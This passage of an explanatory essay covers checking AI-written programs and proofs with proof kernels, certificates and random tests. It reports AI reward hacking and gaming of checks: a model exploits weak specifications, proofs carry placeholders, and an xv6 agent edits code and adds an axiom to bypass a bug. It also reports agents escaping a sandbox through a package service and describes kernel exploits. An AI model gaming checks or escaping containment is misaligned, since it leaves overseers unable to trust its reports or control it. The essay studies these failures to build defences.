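In Lean and Rocq, two widely used proof assistants, each statement is a type and each proof is a program of that type. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Each assistant has a kernel that checks proofs much as a compiler checks types, using a short list of rules and a few axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. The tools that search for proofs can be large and full of bugs, since the kernel rejects any invalid proof they produce.

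For the log filter, let *L* be the log, *s* and *u* the start and end times, and *t*(*e*) the time stamped on entry *e*. The specification says that for every log, every pair of times and every entry,

*e* is in filter(*L*, *s*, *u*) if and only if *e* is in *L* and *s* ≤ *t*(*e*) ≤ *u*.

To prove this, the producer can show that the filter is right for an empty log, and that if it is right for some log, it stays right when another entry is added. The second part has to cover every time the new entry could have, including exactly *u*. The specification requires the filter to return an entry with that time, but the flawed code returns it only if *u* < *u*, which is never true. The producer can't complete the proof, and the proof assistant shows which case is left.

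Nobody had to think of testing an entry stamped 17:00:00, but the person who approved the specification still had to notice the difference between ≤ and <. They only had to check one line for it instead of a whole program.

A weaker specification would allow the flaw. Suppose it requires only that every entry in the output is also in the log. The flawed filter meets this condition, so the producer can prove that it does, and the kernel will rightly accept the proof. A filter that returns nothing would also pass. Even the stronger specification covers only whether an entry appears, so a filter that scrambled the order of the entries would still satisfy it.

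In the cost model, the human part of *V* now depends on the length of the specification, and the rest is computing time. To get a flaw through, the producer needs a gap in the specification, a bug in the kernel or a mistake elsewhere in the trusted base. An accepted proof is therefore strong evidence that the program meets its specification. But sound work also fails the check if the producer can't find a proof, so a missing proof is only weak evidence of a flaw.

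### Proof assistants and solver-based verifiers

In a proof assistant, the producer has to supply the argument, though search tools can fill in routine parts. Solver-based verifiers, such as Dafny and Verus (for Rust programs), automate more of the proof. The producer writes conditions beside the code, such as what must hold when a function starts and finishes. The verifier turns these into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for proofs. This saves effort, but the user has to trust the solver, which is usually a much larger program than a proof kernel.

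Solver-based proofs also break easily. Slides from Lean (2026) describe how Leonardo de Moura created the solver Z3, which helped Microsoft catch thousands of defects. But its proofs were too brittle for verifying whole programs, because small edits to the code could break them. De Moura started Lean in 2013 to combine automatic and interactive proof.

A new version of a prover can fail to verify code that an earlier version proved correct, even if nobody has edited the code. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes this happening to a program he had proved correct in SPARK seven years earlier. The code was still correct, but the latest prover could no longer verify it. Ochem estimated that the repair would take several days of focused work and gave the job to an AI agent. He works for AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools.

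### Success rates since 2025

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on vericoding, which means writing both a program and its proof from a formal specification. Models had five attempts on most tasks and saw the error messages after each failure. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

The order is consistent with solvers making the job easier, but the tasks also differed. Nearly two-thirds of the usable Lean tasks came from a collection that had no counterpart in the other two languages, and some of these required several functions that work together. The success rate on the easier job of proving existing Dafny programs correct had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

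Bursuc and colleagues also had to screen for cheating. Proof languages let people leave placeholders for missing steps while they work, and a model can submit a proof that still contains them as finished. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) describes a stricter review for several benchmarks, including CLEVER, a set of 161 Lean problems in which a model also has to write the specification. A proof counts only if it has no placeholders, leaves the original theorem unchanged and adds no axioms. Without this review, an agent that failed to prove something could assume it. Lean and Rocq can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, so a computer can do much of the review.

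Early agents needed close supervision. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert found that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps alone but needed him to act as project manager. *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (Baudart, Lelarge and colleagues, 2026) later reported that Claude Opus 4.6, working by itself, proved 10 of the 12 problems from a difficult university mathematics competition.

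### An operating system kernel

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) gives the most detailed account of verifying software with agents. It describes the verification of xv6, a small Unix-like operating system kernel with 6,657 lines of code. The proof is about 1.6 million lines of Rocq and took 102 days, including the time to develop the method. It exposed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel.

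Under the main theorem, if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only those words or one of a few listed error messages, however the processor cores interleave their work and even if the power fails. Because the theorem concerns the compiled program, nobody has to trust the compiler. The trusted base still includes Rocq's proof checker and the model of the hardware.

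Proving one theorem about the whole system also checks that its steps fit together. The agents wrote many specifications for individual functions, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich didn't have to audit each one closely, because Rocq would reject the proof of the final theorem if two specifications conflicted. In the log filter, a proof covering both steps would also expose a disagreement between them about the end time.

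The theorem limits what the system may print, but a kernel that never printed anything would satisfy the theorem. Kaashoek and Zeldovich therefore ran xv6 to confirm that it responds. The theorem also doesn't rule out one process leaking data to another.

The agents were good at proofs once they had clear specifications, but poor at finding useful abstractions. For the file system, they first reasoned about the contents of disk blocks, and their specifications became too long and fragile to finish. They made progress after the researchers forced them to describe the system in terms of files and directories. On another task, an agent changed the kernel's code and added an axiom to get around a bug that it hadn't noticed. The project's automatic checks list the axioms that the main theorem depends on, so this kind of shortcut is easy to find.

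### Anthropic and Theorem's proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a broader project that concerned a simpler property. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a company that develops AI for verifying programs, on open-source libraries in Google's OSS-Fuzz project. OSS-Fuzz tests software by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to part of a library.

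Claude turned these tests into specifications that cover every input under 64 MB. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), it proved the specifications for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. For any input under the limit, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check in the code that stops the program if something is wrong). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all.

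The proofs apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design. The model of the computer includes Linux and a fixed amount of memory, and each program does one thing at a time. Compiling the same library for an Intel processor produces different machine code, which the proofs don't cover. The source code may be just as sound there, but showing this requires a further argument.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs have 180 million lines. A person reading one line per second, day and night, would need nearly six years to finish. The people on the project instead had to examine the property and the model of the computer, and the whole effort took a few weeks.

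Claude also found bugs that had survived years of testing, and patched them before proving the repaired programs. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes a bug in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, a case that fuzzing would be unlikely to reach. Another bug was in libexpat, a popular program for reading XML files.

This is good evidence that AI can produce proofs at scale, but 239 is a count of successes, not a success rate, and Anthropic also released specifications for some programs it could not prove. The property "does not crash" is fairly weak because stating it takes no knowledge of what a library is for. That makes the specification easy to write and approve, but the log filter would satisfy it with the flaw still in place, since it returns the wrong list without raising an error.

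Proving that software does the right thing takes a fuller specification. Google DeepMind produced such a proof for the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. Agents wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean about the reasoning behind the encryption and another 5.3 million to show that the compiled library matches its specification. The researchers spent most of their effort on specifications and concluded that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove".

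Checking code against a full specification can expose rare errors. When Apple compared its encryption library with the official standards, it found that an early version of one algorithm was missing a step and could, in rare cases, have produced wrong output. Help Net Security's *Apple makes its quantum-resistant encryption open source* (2026) reports that ordinary testing would probably have missed such problems, and that Apple fixed this one before release.

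### Fermat's Last Theorem

In mathematics, the specification can be much shorter than the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. Reviewers took two months to find a critical gap in it, and he needed about a year to repair it. The published proof is 129 pages long and relies on centuries of earlier work.

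Mathematicians led by Kevin Buzzard began translating a proof into Lean in 2024 and expected the work to take years. In 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude agents had completed a translation in 11 days. The translation has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics in Lean. The agents wrote about six billion tokens, which are short pieces of text. An Anthropic researcher occasionally told them which part to do next.

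The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies. An agent could choose a statement from the graph and prove it without knowing how the others worked. The final proof used 29,500 intermediate theorems, and Lean checked every one, so small error rates couldn't add up across them.

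A reader of such a long proof still has to check that it proves the right statement. A changed definition somewhere in the 13 million lines could turn "Fermat's Last Theorem" into an easier theorem. A separate program therefore confirmed that the final statement matches the one already in Mathlib. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written kernel accepted it. Buzzard reviewed the result and confirmed that it assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics.

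Mathematicians can now accept results whose proofs nobody could read in full. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the proof that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced in November 2026 of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The day after the announcement, the non-profit that develops Lean said it had run the proof through its checker and had full confidence in it.

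### What the proofs cost

People usually compare these projects with seL4, a small operating system kernel that experts verified before AI could help. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years.

| Project | Size of the proof | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 lines | 20 person-years |
| xv6, 6,657 lines of C and assembly | 1.6 million lines | 102 days, two researchers with AI agents |
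| 239 entry points in 123 libraries | 180 million lines | A few weeks |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines | 11 days, about six billion output tokens |

The closest comparison is between the two kernels, xv6 and seL4. If both MIT researchers worked on xv6 every day, they spent a little over half a person-year, less than a thirtieth of what seL4 took. That estimate excludes the cost of running the agents. The researchers also had decades of earlier work to build on, and the two proofs don't establish the same things.

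The newer proof is about ten times longer for each line of code, partly because it follows the hardware in much more detail. Agents may also write longer proofs than people do. The extra length adds little reading, because nobody has to read the proof, but it does take more computing time. Kaashoek and Zeldovich monitored how long Rocq took because slow checks delayed every later change.

Token counts are hard to compare. Baudart and colleagues used about 1.9 billion tokens on the competition problems, or 190 million for each one solved. The output for Fermat's Last Theorem averages only about 200,000 tokens per intermediate theorem. But the count for the competition problems probably includes text that the agents read, and many of the intermediate theorems were much easier than the problems.

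Companies that sell AI verification have reported larger savings. Theorem had AI translate all 1,276 statements in a Rocq textbook into Lean, which took about two person-days of human effort. It estimates that people would have needed 2.75 person-years without AI, a speed-up of 350 times. Nobody did the translation by hand to test that estimate, and a textbook with existing proofs is an easier case than new software. Theorem has raised venture funding, as VentureBeat reports in *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship*, so it has an interest in a large figure. Anthropic has a similar interest because it sells access to Claude models. Zeldovich also co-wrote Anthropic's post about the 123 libraries.

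Inc. Russia reports that a university team's AI tool verified the Signal protocol in half a day for less than $500. A similar job had previously taken three specialists five months. The researcher who led the work has since joined &Truth, a start-up that has raised $70 million to automate verification.

Some doubters also have commercial interests. Will Wilson runs Antithesis, which sells software testing. According to Inc. Russia, his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, but its own tests then found more defects in the verified code. Gerwin Klein and June Andronick, who worked on seL4 and now run a verification company, warned that AI-written specifications can give developers a false sense of security.

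The estimates agree more closely on where people's time now goes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's instructions to their agents were about three times as long as their paper, and much of their work went into designing specifications. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, points out that the rules of mathematics have been settled for centuries, but someone has to write new specifications for each application.

Reading those specifications takes effort as well. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by the cryptography company Succinct, describes proving the mathematics behind a system called VEIL. The work took one to two times as long as writing the research paper about VEIL, and it exposed a real bug. The team never caught Claude taking a shortcut that would have undermined the proof. But the statements that people had to check by eye contained mistakes, and the team found most of them only after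 building a tool that made the statements easier to read.

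## Flaws that survive a machine-checked proof

The log filter can give the investigator a wrong list even if a kernel has accepted a proof that the filter is correct. The specification may be wrong, the kernel may have a bug, or the computer or log may not behave as the proof describes.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

A model in training can quickly learn to exploit a weak specification. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a small language model to write programs in Dafny. The model earned full reward when the verifier accepted a program and partial reward when the program compiled but the verifier rejected it. A filter blocked obvious tricks, such as editing the specification or telling Dafny to skip a proof. On 265 problems outside its training set, the model's average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%.

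Tan then read the model's answers to five of these problems and found that the accepted programs were often very short. In one task, the specification required only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returned zero passed. In another, the specification contained a formula for the answer, and the model's program called that formula. The second program shows little skill but gives the right answer, so only the first would harm a user.

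Five problems are too few to show how much of the 58.1% came from weak specifications. Tan next had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the specifications in a wider collection, and kept 1,149 of the 2,334 tasks. When Tan repeated the training on these, the reward peaked at 24.7%. These tasks were also harder, so the drop doesn't measure the earlier cheating either. Tan later trained a larger model that could read the verifier's error messages and make up to four attempts. Its share of verified programs rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

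Faulty statements are common in formal mathematics too. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five widely used collections of Lean problems, about 10,000 statements in all. The checks raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases a computer could certify the fault, for example by finding numbers for which the supposed theorem is false. Half of these faults were axioms, all in one collection, that let a solver assume the result it was meant to prove. The versions overlap, so the counts aren't error rates.

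Some of the faults come from Lean's conventions. In Lean, dividing by zero gives zero, and 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers, so a formula that looks right to a mathematician can mean something else. Other faults are omissions. The Lean version of one textbook exercise left out the condition that the spaces be finite-dimensional.

These faults can make a prover look worse or better than it is. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove as written. Two AI provers had solved none of them, but after the corrections one solved three and the other solved two. Repairing statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores. Aristotle, an AI system, settled a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős by proving a weaker version than Erdős had intended. Nobody noticed the mistake in the statement until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

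A false statement at least leaves a visibly unfinished proof, because a sound kernel never accepts a complete proof of it. In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) describe supervising Claude Opus 4.5 for about 500 hours as it wrote some 30,000 lines of Lean on the theory of machine learning. Three false statements, one of which failed only for certain parameter values, survived several rounds of review by the AI. Each time, the AI kept reporting that the proof was unfinished and proposed increasingly drastic rewrites. People found the mistakes by constructing counterexamples.

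Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend rechecking the statement when a proof stays unfinished. Judging by the Erdős problem, it also seems worth rechecking when a proof is surprisingly short, since the statement may be too weak.

### Checking the statement

The main defence is for people to read every statement before anyone tries to prove it. These people have to know both the subject and the proof language. Someone who doesn't know that 2 − 3 can be 0 in Lean may approve a statement that is wrong because of it.

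AI models can help people choose which statements to read closely. Ammanamanchi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check 92 problems with known faults for six kinds of error. It found 91% of the errors, but only about a quarter of its warnings were right. Models were best at detecting mismatched definitions and missing conditions. They were much worse at detecting translations that changed a problem's meaning, a mistake that tired human readers are also likely to miss.

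A computer can also search for counterexamples, which can expose a false statement. But a true statement that is too weak has no counterexample. Neither does a statement whose conditions contradict each other, because no case meets them all. Such a statement is easy to prove but useless, so Ammanamanchi and colleagues check separately for impossible conditions.

A more useful way to check a program's specification is to search for *bad programs* that satisfy it, such as the log filter that returns nothing. This search would have exposed Tan's task where zero was always an acceptable answer. Finding none is weaker evidence, because the search may have missed a less obvious bad program.

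Another remedy is to have two people write the specification separately and ask for a proof that the versions are equivalent, meaning that exactly the same programs satisfy both. If one writer includes the filter's end time and the other leaves it out, no such proof exists, because the two versions treat an entry stamped 17:00:00 differently. But if both writers misunderstood the investigator in the same way, the proof will succeed despite the error.

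Equivalence is less informative for mathematical theorems. In logic, any two true theorems imply each other, even unrelated ones, so a proof that two versions are equivalent doesn't show that they mean the same thing. The checker has to compare the definitions instead, which can take work. One collection in the audit included its own definition of a "perfect set" because Lean's library had none at the time. A later version uses the library's definition. Mathematicians switch freely between the two on paper, but in Lean someone has to prove that they agree.

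### Soundness bugs in Rocq and Lean

Even when the statement is right, the user still depends on the kernel. People looking for soundness bugs usually try to prove False, a statement that no consistent logic can prove and from which every other statement follows. In March 2026, the computer scientist Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to search for such proofs and found seven in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel.

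That was weak evidence that Lean's kernel had no such bugs. The following summer, on 22 July, Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had simpler ways to get a bad proof accepted.

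The next bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers' explanation that the kernel had failed to check one part of certain type definitions, and that the supposed disproof exploited this. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False on 28 July, and the developers had a fix ready an hour after his report.

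Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists fixes for three further soundness bugs, along with several changes that make the kernel check more of its own assumptions. In September, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) described three more ways to prove False, all of which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models. The developers had thus fixed eight known soundness bugs in under two months. The blog Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

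Honest work rarely triggers such a bug, and the three from September require deliberately constructed input. But a producer can learn an exploit without intending harm. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an older bug that let one of Lean's proof-search commands report success although the kernel had never checked the theorem. At least three proofs claimed for the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on it. That bug was outside the kernel, but a model rewarded for accepted proofs has the same incentive to exploit one inside it.

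### Comparator and independent kernels

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, recommends stricter checks for proofs from untrusted sources and puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as malicious ones. A Lean file can run arbitrary code when Lean processes it, and it can change how Lean interprets a theorem's statement. If the producer wrote the whole file, a mark in the editor showing that the theorem is proved therefore doesn't establish much.

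For these cases the developers recommend a tool called comparator, which is similar to a checker that Rute (2025) had proposed in a discussion among Lean users. The user writes the theorem's statement in a separate file that the producer can't access. Comparator then builds the producer's proof inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to confine any malicious code, and exports the finished proof as data. Outside the sandbox, it runs the kernel on this data and checks that the proved theorem is the one the user stated.

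This was enough to stop the bug of 22 July, because the malicious program never runs in the same process as the kernel. It couldn't stop the false Collatz disproof, which exploited the kernel through the exported proof itself. When comparator used only the official kernel, one of the three further bugs fixed in August also got past it. The user also has to trust the sandbox, comparator's own code and the statement in the separate file.

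An independent kernel can catch errors that Lean's official kernel misses. The best known is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, has argued that when several kernels check a proof, a single exploit must defeat all of them to succeed.

In July, the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted Kumar's disproof. That version of nanoda didn't have the official kernel's bug, but it had an unrelated one that its maintainer had only just fixed. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that a single proof can exploit both bugs. The official kernel skipped part of the proof, so that part could contain something that nanoda would wrongly accept. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

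This case doesn't refute De Moura's argument, but a second kernel offers less protection than it may seem to. If two kernels have unrelated bugs, an accidental error is very unlikely to trigger both. An adversary, however, can look for a bug in each kernel separately and then try to combine them. A second kernel therefore adds the work of finding another bug, rather than multiplying the difficulty. Combining bugs won't always work, since one kernel may reject the input that exploits a bug in the other. When an OpenAI agent wrote two exploits for one of the September bugs, nanoda caught both.

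The extra kernel still seems worth running because it takes so little time. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* reports that a new kernel written from scratch checked all of Mathlib in about 37 minutes. It declined a few other tests, so it can't yet replace the official kernel for every proof. Users can also keep old proofs and recheck them after each bug fix, which would expose a proof that had passed only because of a bug. Fooling the kernels is becoming easier as AI models get better at finding bugs, but developers can use the same models to find the bugs first.

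How much a second kernel adds depends on where its code came from. Lean4lean also had the July bug, because its author had carried over the relevant part of the official kernel. Two other kernels, described in Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* and *Checker "nanobruijn"*, are modified copies of nanoda and could have inherited its mistakes. Separately written code can also share errors, as the program versions in the replication experiments did. Nanoda accepted a false proof based on another of the September bugs, but the developers believe lean4lean would have rejected it.

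No number of kernels can protect against a contradiction in the logic itself. As Kang and Kim (2026) point out in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent logic strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Such a contradiction is a much smaller worry than a kernel bug. Every proof in the same logic depends on the same assumption of consistency, which mathematicians have studied for about a century, whereas each untested program brings new assumptions.

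### Compilers, runtimes and the code around the proof

Some proofs depend on software outside the kernel. Lean's kernel can do calculations itself, but slowly, so Lean also offers native evaluation, which runs compiled code and trusts the result. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes how the security company used GPT-5.6 to find a text-handling function whose compiled code disagreed with its logical definition. The company used this contradiction to derive a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fit in a screenshot, and Lean 4.33.1 marked it as checked.

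Lean's list of the axioms behind the theorem included an extra one, which meant that the proof relied on compiled code. The flaw did not come from the kernel. A checker who accepts only Lean's three standard axioms would have rejected the proof. This restriction is somewhat inconvenient, because some proofs take much longer without native evaluation.

A verified program also relies on the software that runs it. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data, for any data under a gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes how the blog's author had a Claude agent attack lean-zip in April 2026. The author first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn that the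 code was verified and give up. The agent then ran the program about 105 million times on generated inputs.

It found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the unverified part of lean-zip that reads archive files. This code used the size stated in a file without checking it, so a tiny file could make the program run out of memory and crash. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. For an extremely large request, the runtime could set aside far too little memory and then write past the end of it. Every version of Lean up to that point had this bug.

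The result is encouraging for the verified code, but it doesn't show that the proofs alone caused it. Lean is a restricted language that prevents most memory errors, and in its own assessment the agent credited much of the result to Lean's types. The tests also checked mainly for crashes and memory errors, so they provide little evidence about wrong output.

A user who read only this theorem could also easily think it covers more than it does. It applies only to files that lean-zip itself compressed, while an attacker would send a file made in some other way. A "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, if the matching decompressor did the same. The developers did prove other properties.

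The same pattern had appeared in 2011, when researchers tested CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, and found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation stages. It therefore makes sense to test verified software too, concentrating on the parts the proof does not cover.

### Timing, hardware and the physical world

A proof covers only what its model of the program describes. Suppose a program checks passwords one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch. It can be proved to accept only the correct password, but a wrong guess takes slightly longer to fail when its first few characters are right. An attacker who measures the delay can work out the password piece by piece. To rule out this flaw, the specification has to include timing, and the model has to describe how long the processor takes.

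Hardware can also behave differently from the model. A common example is the landing software of NASA's Perseverance rover. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, by Andrew Dickson, notes that the software's guarantee covered programming errors in the onboard computer, but not a defective transistor or the physical process of landing on Mars.

The log filter has a similar gap, although it runs entirely on the company's servers. Its specification concerns the time stamped on each entry, while the investigator wants to know when somebody opened the file. If one server's clock runs ten seconds fast, it stamps a 16:59:55 access as 17:00:05. The filter leaves the entry out, as specified, so the investigator doesn't see it. No proof about the filter's code can reveal this, because the mistake is in the data.

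Kang and Kim's larger example is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment through the one component with limited internet access, a service for downloading software packages. OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand, but on the false assumption that the service could only fetch packages. Kang and Kim argue that a proof based on the same assumption would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

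### The argument that verification is overrated

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software, focuses his criticism on this gap. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he argues that something can go wrong between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the program, and between the program and the real world. He likes formal verification and broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but he disputes the claim that proofs could guarantee the safety of AI systems acting in the world.

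Hatfield-Dodds mainly criticizes a proposal called Guaranteed Safe AI, which has three parts: a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves that the AI's actions meet the specification within the model. He argues that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather people listed the possible dangers and examined each one directly. Another proposal would require DNA synthesis machines to prove that their products are safe for people. He thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since nobody knows what much of human DNA does.

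He also doubts that anyone can verify a large AI model itself. Even a small one has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can handle. Treating the model's rounded arithmetic as exact would simplify verification but make the conclusions irrelevant. This objection applies less to AI-produced work, because the checker verifies the finished program, not the model that wrote it.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be useful without being exact. The model must be *sound*, meaning that its description of the world is true, but the description can leave a lot open. For example, it might specify only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If a machine is safe at every temperature below 50, the proof doesn't depend on the exact temperature. The model can also give bounds on probabilities, so a guarantee might be that the chance of overheating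 is at most 1%.

The defenders also propose a runtime monitor, a separate program that compares what happens with what the model allows. If the temperature reaches 51, the monitor switches the machine to a simpler, more cautious mode. They add that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least puts these in writing where others can examine them.

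This is a good answer when people know which quantities matter and can measure them. A wide safety margin makes up for imprecise knowledge of the temperature. It doesn't help with something the model omits, such as an unexpected ability of the package service, which a monitor may not measure either. Hatfield-Dodds's criticism is therefore strongest for systems that act in complicated surroundings, especially where an adversary is looking for whatever the model omits. It is much weaker for a compression library or a log filter, where people can describe most of the relevant behaviour in advance, though even there they can overlook something as ordinary as a clock. A monitor that compared the servers' clocks would warn the investigator about the missing entry, but somebody would have to think of adding that comparison.

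## Certificates, tests and records delivered with the work

A monitor can compare the servers' clocks only if each server sends a clock reading with its log entries. A checker can likewise require an AI to submit evidence with every piece of work, and reject any work that arrives without it. A machine-checked proof is the strongest kind of evidence, but other kinds take less effort to produce and are still quick to check.

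This rule shifts effort from the checker to the producer. An honest producer often has the evidence already, just as someone who multiplies two primes knows the factors. A producer with flawed work has to forge the evidence or offer evidence that the flaw doesn't affect. In the cost model, *V* falls because the checker tests the evidence instead of searching the work, and *A* rises by the effort needed for the forgery. However, the checker also rejects sound work that lacks evidence.

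Some evidence takes almost no effort to forge. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) mentions an experiment at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, with an AI assistant for the checklist that authors fill in for their papers. Compliance improved, but authors could fool the assistant with made-up justifications. A language model can write a plausible justification in seconds, so requiring one hardly raises *A*.

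### Certificates for single computations

A certifying algorithm returns a certificate with every answer. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 1,615 and 2,261 is 323. Division confirms that 323 goes into both numbers, but not that nothing larger does. A certifying version of the program also returns 3 and −2, because

3 × 1,615 − 2 × 2,261 = 323.

Any number that divides both 1,615 and 2,261 must also divide 3 × 1,615 − 2 × 2,261, which equals 323, so no common divisor can be larger than 323. If the program had wrongly answered 19, which also divides both numbers, it could not have found whole numbers to use in place of 3 and 2 that make the result 19.

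The user has to trust only the short program that checks the certificate, not the program that found the answer. Unlike a correctness proof, which covers every input, a certificate covers only one answer. But if a certifying program returns a wrong answer on its thousandth run, it can't supply a valid certificate for that answer, and the user finds out immediately.

The log filter can do something similar if the log is sorted by time. The entries from any period then form one unbroken block, so the filter can return the block's position. A checking program then confirms that the first and last entries in the block fall within the period, that the entry before the block is earlier than the start time, and that the entry after it is later than the end time. If the filter omits an entry stamped 17:00:00 from a period ending at 17:00:00, the result fails the check because that entry isn't later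 than the end time. This catches the flaw the first time it affects a search, even if nobody thought of testing the end time. The checking program must still implement "later than" correctly.

A satisfiability solver determines whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. Engineers translate many questions about chips and software into this form. If such a choice exists, it serves as the certificate. Otherwise, the solver can write a proof log, where each line adds a condition that follows from earlier ones by a simple rule, until the conditions contradict each other. Suppose a formula requires "*a* or *b*", "*a* or not *b*", "not *a* or *b*", and "not *a* or not *b*". The first two conditions force *a* to be true and the last two force it to be false, so the log can end there. Proof logs can be enormous, but a small program can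 replay them without information about how the solver searched.

Some proof logs are very long. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to show that any division of the numbers from 1 to 7,825 into two groups leaves three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*² in the same group. The proof took up about 200 terabytes. Replaying a log can take as long as the original search, so checking may save no computing time, but a false "no" caused by a bug in the solver can't pass the check.

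### Checking a matrix product

For some computations the checker needs no certificate, only a little randomness. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices (square tables of numbers), *X* and *Y*, takes about *n*³ steps by the standard method. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much quicker way to check a claimed product *Z*. The checker picks a column *w* of *n* random zeros and ones and tests whether

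*X* × (*Y* × *w*) = *Z* × *w*.

Multiplying a matrix by a column takes about *n*² steps. The checker does this three times per round and never multiplies *X* by *Y*.

If *Z* is right, the two sides always match. If it is wrong, the difference *D* = *XY* − *Z* has a nonzero entry, say *d* in row *i* and column *j*. The two sides match only if *D* × *w* is zero in every row, including row *i*. With the rest of *w* fixed, changing its *j*th entry from 0 to 1 changes row *i* of *D* × *w* by *d*, so at most one of the two values can give zero. Each round therefore misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/2.

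Suppose the bottom-right number in a two-by-two product should be 50 and the producer gives 51. The check misses the error when the second entry of *w* is 0 and catches it when that entry is 1. After 20 independent rounds, the chance of missing a wrong product is at most 1 in 1,048,576. With *n* = 10,000, those rounds take about 6 billion steps, while standard multiplication takes a trillion.

This large verification advantage doesn't depend on the kind of flaw. The check is as likely to catch one wrong entry among 100 million as a table full of them, and as likely to catch deliberate errors as accidental ones. But the producer must not be able to predict *w*. If the checker reused the same columns, a producer who learned them could construct a wrong product that passes. The guarantee also assumes exact arithmetic. When computers round their results, the checker has to allow small differences,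 and errors of that size can get through.

### Matching a program to its source code

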